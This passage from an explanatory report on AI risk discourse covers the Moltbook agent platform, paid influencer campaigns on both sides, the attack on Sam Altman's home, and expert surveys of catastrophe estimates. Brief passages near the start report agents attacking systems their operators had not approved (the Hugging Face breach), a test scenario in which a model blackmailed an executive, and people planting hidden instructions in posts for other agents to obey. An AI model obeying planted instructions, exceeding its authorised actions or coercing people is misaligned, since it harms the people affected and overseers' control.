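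*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) offers more systematic evidence, based partly on timing. Agents left alone tend to post at regular intervals, while those whose owners keep intervening post irregularly. The paper measures this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give a value of 0, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same average but give about 1.1. A restart of the platform provided a second test. Agents had to log in again, and those running unattended had to wait until their owners noticed.

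The study examined the origins of six viral phenomena. In four of them, the first agents to post showed irregular timing, or the topic declined sharply after the restart. The platform's own design had encouraged the fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. Irregular timing suggests human involvement but does not prove it, and it does not show whether a person wrote a post or only proposed its subject. It still undermines the inference that agents had begun plotting against people on their own. The agents were also poorly placed to conspire, since when one commented on another's post, the other almost never reciprocated. Such exchanges were 23 times rarer than in human social networks.

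Even when an agent posts on schedule, its owner and its training data influence the views it expresses. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, with varying precision. Fortune (2026) explains that language models have also learned from science fiction and Reddit, so they readily produce text about rebellious robots and requests for a private chat.

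The correction fared better than the one about the drone, at least in the press, where several outlets quoted Stewart in the same articles that introduced readers to the site. Some agents did post unattended, though, so it would also be wrong to call the whole thing fake. A less dramatic danger was that people used agents to send mass spam and to plant hidden instructions in posts, which other agents might read and obey.

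### The break-in that happened

The Hugging Face breach also began in a test, but Hugging Face is a real company, while the drone's operator and the executive in the server room were fictional. Anthropic has also published a report on unintended actions by its own models during evaluations and internal use.

A fair summary of the blackmail story has to say that it happened in a test, because otherwise readers would take the fictional victim for a real person. Leaving the test out of the Hugging Face story omits how the attack began, but saying "it was only a test" is more misleading, because the victim was real.

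In describing the breach, Amodei emphasised a swarm of agents, while the UN-appointed experts stressed human carelessness. Someone who repeats only one of these accounts leaves out what the other emphasised. Forlini's comparison with a crime fairly describes the act, but crimes usually also require intent, and Summerfield and colleagues dispute, among other things, whether a model can have any.

Amodei's fear that a similar swarm could take over the internet is a forecast. A post claiming that the agents had already done so, or had tried to, would be false. That error would not make the forecast wrong or the breach less serious.

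Hamilton's correction to the drone story established that the Air Force had never run the simulation, but it did not rule out an AI system attacking something its operators had not approved. Three years later, a group of agents carried out such an attack.

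## Who pays for videos about AI risk

Some creators are paid to retell AI tests and incidents, and others are paid to praise the industry. American viewers often can't tell who is paid. No federal rule requires influencers to disclose payment for political support, and only a few states have such a rule, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August. Most of what outsiders know comes from grant pages, campaign finance records and a sales pitch that journalists obtained, so sponsors who publish their terms are much easier to study.

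### Money for warnings

Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. More recently, safety groups have begun paying people with large audiences to address the general public.

ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos it posted on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored on Hank Green's popular science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. Those figures overstate what the money added, because many of SciShow's followers would have watched the episode whoever sponsored it, though they would probably not have looked for ControlAI themselves.

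The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, gives grants to creators. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. *Digital Media Accelerator*, the programme's public page, lists the kinds of work the institute might support, including explainer videos, a daily TikTok news account and a podcast. Creators must disclose the support "in a manner appropriate for their platform". Since September 2026 the institute has given priority to work about the industry's race to replace people, harmful incidents, and loss of control. Grants on these terms can influence which subjects creators choose even if nobody edits their scripts.

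The institute also pays for conventional campaigning. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the institute could spend up to $8 million on its Protect What's Human campaign, starting in five states. One of the advertisements featured a mother talking about her child's suicide, according to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety", 2026). The public-relations firm running the campaign sought builders, teachers, parents and veterans to appear as creators.

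The Frame Fellowship brought about a dozen creators to the San Francisco area for eight weeks in early 2026. Its advertisement, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production help. During those weeks, 60 percent of each fellow's content had to concern AI's effects on society. That could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe, so a fellow could meet the quota without mentioning extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mostly about jobs.

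Akshyae Singh, who led the fellowship, had also proposed a more closely managed program. In *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, Singh (2025) asked donors for up to $55,000 to pay more than 100 small creators $100 to $400 per video, depending on its views after seven days. Singh's team would supply talking points and check each video for accuracy before publication, while creators decided how to present the material. Ten creators had already made at least 15 videos, but the expansion had raised nothing with six days left. Tying pay to views would have given creators a reason to choose whatever wording attracted the most attention, although the accuracy check might have limited that.

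On 5 September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in a video that a lobbying firm had offered her a large sum to promote the claim that AI would soon destroy humanity. According to Huxiu, the script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look, and the firm would not reveal its client. She refused the offer. Even if her account is accurate, nobody can attribute the offer to ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute or any other known group without the client's name.

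### Viewing time per dollar

Donors to safety videos have tried to calculate what they get for their money. Chen and Abramovitch (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, borrowed the approach of GiveWell, an organisation that compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. They collected costs and viewing figures for YouTube channels and calculated "quality-adjusted viewer minutes":

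**Adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm**

Qa is the value of the audience, set at 1 for a random human and higher for influential people. Qf measures how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the evaluator agrees with the message. Chen and Abramovitch then divided the result by the cost, counting unpaid work and subtracting income from advertising and sponsors.

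Suppose a 10-minute video costs $5,000 and gets 100,000 views, and the average viewer watches a third of it. That is about 330,000 minutes, or 66 minutes per dollar. If the evaluator sets Qa at 4 and the other two factors at 1, the figure rises to 264. With a Qa of 12, it would be 792 for the same viewing time. Chen and Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12 and the audience of another channel, Rational Animations, a 4, largely because the people they asked kept naming Miles.

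They concluded that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. They also estimated, without adjusting for quality, that a dollar would buy about 8 minutes of promoted viewing on YouTube, or 10 minutes from someone paid the world's average income to watch. In the example above, three quarters of the 264 minutes come from a judgment about the audience, so the scoring may account for some of the channels' apparent advantage over advertising. A fairer comparison would apply the same factors to the channels and the alternatives, or leave all the figures unadjusted.

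The data were also shaky. Michaël Trazzi, who makes safety videos, complained in a comment that the analysis had understated his short videos' viewing time tenfold. He calculated 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, while the analysis listed 18. Part of the difference came from cost. Trazzi counted $8,000 for four weeks of funded work, while Abramovitch counted about $26,000 for thirteen weeks, including the unpaid ones. Combining Trazzi's viewing time with Abramovitch's cost gives about 120 adjusted minutes per dollar. Trazzi also pointed out that the analysis had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel, when the podcast had about 1 million.

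Even a perfect count of minutes watched would not measure persuasion. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) proposes counting viewers' actions instead. Siliconversations, a small channel, made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives using ControlAI's tool. The video had at most 80,000 views but led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. Trazzi understood from people involved that a collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. However, counting emails favours videos that ask for them and would miss a viewer who changed career years later.

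These estimates have helped raise money as well as guide how it is spent. Mox, which planned a fellowship for video creators, advertised the opportunity as "attention arbitrage" at about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. Chen later co-founded the Frame Fellowship, and Trazzi makes the kind of videos being evaluated, so both had an interest in how donors judge such work.

### Money for the industry's message

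The largest sums on the industry's side go into elections. In August 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a $100 million network of super PACs called Leading the Future (Fortune, 2025). Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports politicians from both parties who favour light regulation and opposes those it sees as holding the industry back. By 2026 it had more than $140 million in contributions and commitments, according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article.

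Its election advertisements often have little to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns, describes another that promoted a Democrat in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA". These advertisements may affect who writes the rules for AI, but they do not try to persuade viewers that AI is safe.

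An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, runs the public campaign. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the non-profit would advertise for federal rules to replace state ones. In April 2026 a marketing agency, SM4, used a brief from Build American AI to offer lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about AI and China. One sample script ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences, many of them women who post about family life.

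Taylor Lorenz revealed the offer in *WIRED*. Some of the resulting posts were labelled as advertisements but did not name Build American AI, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies. Viewers therefore could not tell from these posts that AI investors had paid for them. Some creators refused the offer because they disliked the emphasis on China or did not want to make their lifestyle videos political (IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*). Build American AI also spent nearly $500,000, mostly on advertisements, to build a mailing list that it presented as evidence of grassroots support. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* describes this as a classic tactic.

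A larger, better hidden operation may have run on X. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably received money to share articles about AI, usually without disclosing the payment. The links in their posts passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and other responses. Of at least two dozen campaigns about AI, most favoured the industry or the Trump administration's policies, some attacked "AI doomers", and only three promoted articles that urged caution.

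The tracking address is strong evidence that Urban Legend organised the campaigns, but weaker evidence of who paid for them. One post named Build American AI. Others promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, and several supported the chipmaker Nvidia's interests, though a client might commission a campaign that helps Nvidia without Nvidia's involvement. Urban Legend declined to comment.

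AI companies are not all on one side. Public First, a network set up to counter Leading the Future, supports tighter regulation. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions more to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that it does not spend the money on elections. Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech", although Transformer notes that its only disclosed donor is Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million for or against one New York candidate, Alex Bores.

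| Payer | What the money is for | Sum | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, creator grants | Videos, podcasts and newsletters about AI risk | $100,000 a month, planned | Creators must disclose the support |
| Future of Life Institute, Protect What's Human | Campaign for AI regulation | Up to $8 million | The institute announced it in its own name |
| Build American AI | Influencer videos about AI and China | $5,000 per video, offered | Some posts had an ad label but no payer's name |
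| Leading the Future | Elections and digital advertising | More than $140 million, including commitments | Campaign finance records list its super PACs' donors |
| Public First and its non-profit | Elections and advocacy for tighter rules | $1 million from Amodei, and millions from Anthropic | The non-profit has disclosed one donor |

A monthly plan, a spending limit and a fundraising total can't be added together. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors, but that figure covers both networks. Leading the Future's total is more than 100 times what the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on creators in a year. This is a fair measure of who has more money for politics, but not of who pays for more videos about AI. At SM4's rate, the institute's monthly budget would buy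 20 videos.

### Alarm as a funded campaign

David Sacks, the investor and Trump adviser who suspected that someone had orchestrated Coxon's resignation, has blamed consumers' negative feelings about AI on the industry's opponents, whom he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, instead blames the industry for a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic", arguing that it uses talk of doom to create hype and influence regulation. The blog fromjason.xyz criticises Hank Green's videos on similar grounds, arguing that AI companies want rules that would destroy their open-source competitors.

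The grants and sponsorships show that a funded campaign exists. Two of the safety movement's most influential backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also have a conflict of interest because they were early investors in Anthropic. Opposing super PACs accuse the movement of promoting rules that would favour the company. Anthropic replies that it wants more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the labs. But he sees a real risk that many advocates are "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies.

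Sacks's claim about the campaign's effect is harder to defend. Videos on existential risk received only a small share of views in Free Systems' sample. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. People have other reasons to dislike the industry, including data centres and threats to their jobs. Sacks is also a participant in this contest, since he has launched his own AI super PAC.

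Payment doesn't show that a speaker is insincere or that they agree with the sponsor. A sponsor may enable someone to say more of what they already believe. But after making a paid post with ControlAI, Green said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he took other views seriously. The accusation of insincerity is strongest when a sponsor writes the script and hides its identity, as in Hossenfelder's account and the offers from SM4.

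Viewers also can't tell whether a video is accurate from whether it was sponsored, because both paid and unpaid creators can describe an experiment correctly or get it wrong. But knowing the sponsor helps viewers guess what a video might leave out, which is a good reason to require disclosure.

### Extinction warnings as advertising

Like Marcus, the communication scholar Michael Serazio thinks that talk of doom helps AI companies raise money, and he adds that it promotes the product to ordinary customers. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, reasons that if a machine can wipe out civilisation, customers will believe it can answer their emails. He grants that the risks can be real, but thinks that warnings from Coxon and Amodei help sell AI whether or not they intend it. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly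 argues that stories about rogue agents impress investors, and considers environmental damage the greater threat.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing fits this argument well. According to Huxiu, the company announced that frontier AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and, on the same page, gave a price of $125 per million output tokens (the small units of text a model writes) for the 12 organisations it would admit. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. A defender could say that a company worried about misuse should restrict access, and that doing so turns away paying customers. The argument and this defence may both be right.

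Serazio's own study of more than seventy recent television commercials for AI raises a difficulty, because he found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies advertising to ordinary customers seem to prefer promising convenience to warning of extinction. Warnings might still attract investors, who look for different things. Researchers could test this by comparing funding or share prices before and after prominent warnings, but they would have to separate the effects of the warnings from those of the new products that often accompany them.

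The industry's spending also counts against the general theory that extinction warnings help AI companies. If they reliably did, the industry's allies would probably not pay for attacks on the people who issue them. And ControlAI asks governments to ban superintelligence, which would hurt any company trying to sell it. Serazio's argument is more convincing when applied to particular statements by companies that are raising money.

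### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. Local prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Federal prosecutors also charged him. The prosecutors' accounts are allegations.

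According to the federal complaint, the suspect was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document in which he wrote that he planned to kill Altman. The document appeared to list the names of other AI chief executives (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report that it was partly about AI's supposed risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

Less is known about what the man accused of attacking the OpenAI CEO's home had read. A Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. About two years before the attack, he had joined the Discord forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. In OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), PauseAI says he had no role in the group and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence,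 though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The document gives this accusation some support because it suggests that the suspect saw extinction as a reason for the attack, which is a stronger connection than owning the book.

The published evidence does not establish that the warnings caused the attack. Someone already inclined to violence may look for a cause that seems to justify it, and someone already frightened of AI may seek out books and forums that share the fear. The evidence does not show which came first or what else was happening in the attacker's life, and it does not connect him with any sponsored video. Videos about existential risk have drawn tens of millions of views, so exposure to them very rarely leads to an attack like this one. Even a very small increase in the danger per viewer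 could matter across so large an audience, but a single case cannot show whether such an increase exists.

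## What surveys of AI experts find

People on every side of the argument about AI catastrophe quote experts, and surveys of experts give widely different numbers. In the best-known survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5 percent. Among a group of leading figures in AI safety, the typical answer was 25 percent. When researchers could name any worry, about 3 percent of their answers mentioned existential risk. These surveys asked different people different questions, so all three results can be accurate.

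### Where the 5 percent comes from

The 5 percent figure comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers offered $50 to the 18,459 authors for whom they had working email addresses, and 15 percent responded.

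In response to one question, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.3 percent, close to the real results. If the highest answer were 40 instead of 80, the mean would fall to 12.3 percent and the median would stay at 5. Answers can be far above 5 but not below zero, so a minority of very worried researchers pulls the mean up. The median describes the typical researcher better, but it doesn't show that minority. In the real survey, 47 percent of those who answered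 this question gave at least 10 percent.

Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, omitting that the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace (2025) acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, and sees some signs that the share is low.

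### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. It also asked all of them a more general question. They were to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

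| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by advances in AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by advances in AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
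| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median estimate twice as high as those asked about AI advances as a whole. Researchers were assigned to the questions at random, so differences in temperament probably don't explain the gap. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, as the availability heuristic would predict. The general question, which asked people to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, had the lowest mean, perhaps because people hesitate to put most of the total on one.

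The same researchers were even less consistent about dates. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date moved to 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues report both results and warn against treating such predictions as reliable.

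In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues found a more drastic effect. They gave one group of respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of respondents who answered in percentages. If AI researchers reacted the same way, the 5 percent median would mean very little. Grace doubts they would, because someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1 percent, not 5. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but only an experiment on AI researchers could settle the question.

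### Objections to the sample

Several AI researchers said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey leaned towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at everything. The general question in the last row of the table does require this, but the three extinction questions do not, and their mean answers were higher. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

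Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funds from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to respondents in order to attract people with no interest in the subject.

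The more serious problem is that 85 percent of the researchers did not reply. About 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, but their answers don't show how many of the others would have done so. If only 30 percent of the others would have, the share among all the researchers would be 34 percent, and the median estimate would fall below 5 percent.

Grace offers indirect evidence that people worried about AI risk were not more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and about 95 percent of those who answered one question finished the survey. Only 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers cannot have been a large share of the sample. Respondents who had thought about those effects only a little or very little,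 and so had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about them, also gave a median of 5 percent.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspected that other busy senior people would too. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were indeed less likely to take part, at 69 percent of the average author's rate. But 59 percent of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, almost the same share as in the whole sample. Length of career made more difference, with the share falling to 48 percent among people with at least 20 years in their field. Mitchell also noted that the survey left out AI ethics conferences, where researchers might have ranked other dangers higher, and adjusting for citations cannot correct that omission.

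Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly argues that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Grace agrees that the answers are rough guesses but defends collecting them. She argues that the survey disproves the earlier claim that nobody working in AI was worried, and that governments have to act on somebody's guess in any case.

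AI Impacts also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A respondent can consistently think that most people worry about AI for bad reasons and still give extinction a 5 percent chance.

### Has anyone repeated the survey?

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", replying to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), and repeated in October that they were coming. By May 2026 AI Impacts had posted no newer results on its blog, so the 2023 results appear to be the latest. They predate the Hugging Face breach and much of what people now argue about.

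A separate survey suggests that opinion may have shifted towards slowing AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked 675 researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower one and 38 percent a faster one. But the surveys asked different questions, and someone might want the frontier labs to slow down while hoping that AI for medicine speeds up.

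### "What worries you most about AI?"

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how Karanam read the replies and sorted them by hand. Of 3,718 answers, 10.6 percent mentioned malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse, 8.8 percent misinformation and 7.1 percent jobs. Existential risk appeared in 3.4 percent, less often than hype or the public's poor understanding of AI.

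Another 4.0 percent of answers mentioned alignment and control, and 1.0 percent mentioned disempowerment. These worries are close to existential risk, and the boundaries between them depend on who sorts the answers. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4 percent of answers. The shares for all topics add up to about 137 percent, so some answers were counted under more than one topic and the true figure may be lower.

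Karanam's subtitle answers the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not", but the survey can't support that answer. It shows that researchers rarely mention existential risk first, not that they are unconcerned about it. Similarly, many car owners asked what worries them most about driving would probably mention the cost of fuel or repairs, but they still wear seat belts because they know a fatal crash is possible.

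Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe can vary independently of what they worry about most. If 100 researchers all put the chance at 5 percent but worry more about misinformation, which they see every day, the median estimate is 5 percent and nobody names existential risk as their top worry. If 97 of them instead think catastrophe is impossible and three are certain of it, existential risk gets 3 percent of the answers, as in London, but the median estimate is zero.

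The two findings are compatible, because the researchers who produced the 5 percent median ranked dangers much as the London respondents did. AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven dangers deserved over the next 30 years. About 86 percent said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other danger. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, behind inequality and biased decisions.

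Grace, who runs the rival survey, criticises the London survey because its response rate was only 4 percent and it apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The low response rate is still a fair objection, but it casts more doubt on exact figures such as 3.4 percent than on the ranking of worries, on which the two surveys agree.

### The same question for different groups

Groups of experts differ even when they are asked the same question. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. According to a summary by Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 3 percent among AI experts, 2 percent among specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75 percent among 15 people who study existential risk in general. Among 88 superforecasters, whose past forecasts have proved unusually accurate, it was 0.38 percent, about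 a twelfth of the existential-risk specialists' figure. Specialists know more about the subject, but they may have chosen it because they were already worried, and the superforecasters' accuracy on events a year or two away may not carry over to one that has never happened.

Volunteers give higher figures still. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting exercise whose participants were largely junior AI professionals. Three quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, while 38 percent of AI Impacts' respondents gave them a chance of 10 percent or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' extinction question was about 50 percent. The audience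 had chosen to attend, and many of them may not have been experts.

The 25 percent figure comes from a February 2026 survey of people attending a small summit for leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The organisers warned that the sample was skewed because people who think the danger is negligible seldom build a career on reducing it.

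The question also covered every cause, without mentioning AI. One respondent wrote that most of the risk came from the side effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Quoting the result as a 25 percent chance that AI will kill everyone therefore misstates both the cause and the outcome.

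### One in five, but of what?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a much nearer period, the five years to late 2030. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI in a three-round Delphi study, a method in which participants give ratings and reasons, read one another's anonymous replies and may then revise their own.

On average, experts gave the highest probability of catastrophe to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves. They estimated a 21.5 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4 percent) that such systems would cause catastrophic harm if companies and governments carried on as they were. The average for competition between developers or states was 16.6 percent.

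Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in modern history, but it is about one person in 8,000. The botnet attack that Amodei fears would qualify even if nobody died, because it would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An expert can therefore consistently put the chance of catastrophic harm at 21.5 percent and the chance of extinction at well under 1 percent. The 21.5 percent figure is also a mean, so comparing it with AI Impacts' median of 5 percent would be misleading even if the two surveys had asked about the same event.

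For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate was at least 10 percent. The study gives no overall probability, and adding up its figures would not produce one because the risks overlap heavily. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and the race between developers might have helped cause it. This overlap means the 18 risks can't be treated as independent, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 at about 85 percent.

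Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. They also suspect that the thresholds were not equally severe and that small changes to them could push some risks above or below 10 percent. The experts expected that if developers and governments took practical measures, the number of risks at 10 percent or more would fall from 18 to five, although dangerous capabilities would still be among them. Like Amodei, these experts treat the danger as dependent on what people do.

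### Do experts worry more when they know more?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether experts' opinions on AI risk are related to their knowledge of AI safety. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Participants said how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then rated their agreement with nine statements about risk.

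Many participants were unfamiliar with AI safety concepts. Some 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Participants who knew the theory better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15 percent of participants familiar with it agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41 percent of the others.

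Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. On this reading, a researcher who thinks an off switch solves the problem has not encountered the argument that a capable system might prevent anyone from using it. A computer vision specialist may not know this literature, just as a programmer may not know much about security.

The link could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety than people who think the worry foolish. About 9 percent of Field's sample, or some ten people, worked on AI safety, and many of them were recruited through the fellowship that supported the study. They knew the terms and rejected the idea that people exaggerate the risks, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. In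 a sample of 111, ten such people could produce much of the link. Calculating it for academics alone would be a simple check.

The link is also modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which means one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that alarm comes from ignorance of how AI works.

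In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and one was a magazine article that avoided existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had some effect. But only 87 people continued past the reading, roughly 22 for each text, and a few pages teach much less than years of study.

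AI Impacts' larger sample offers some evidence against a strong version of either explanation. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to, or somewhat higher than, those given by respondents who had thought less about them. If knowledge or self-selection had a strong effect, the difference should have been bigger, although people can think a lot about a topic without knowing its literature.

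About 77 percent of Field's sample, including both sceptics and worriers, thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43 percent of the full sample thought that people generally overstate them.

### Inside the frontier labs

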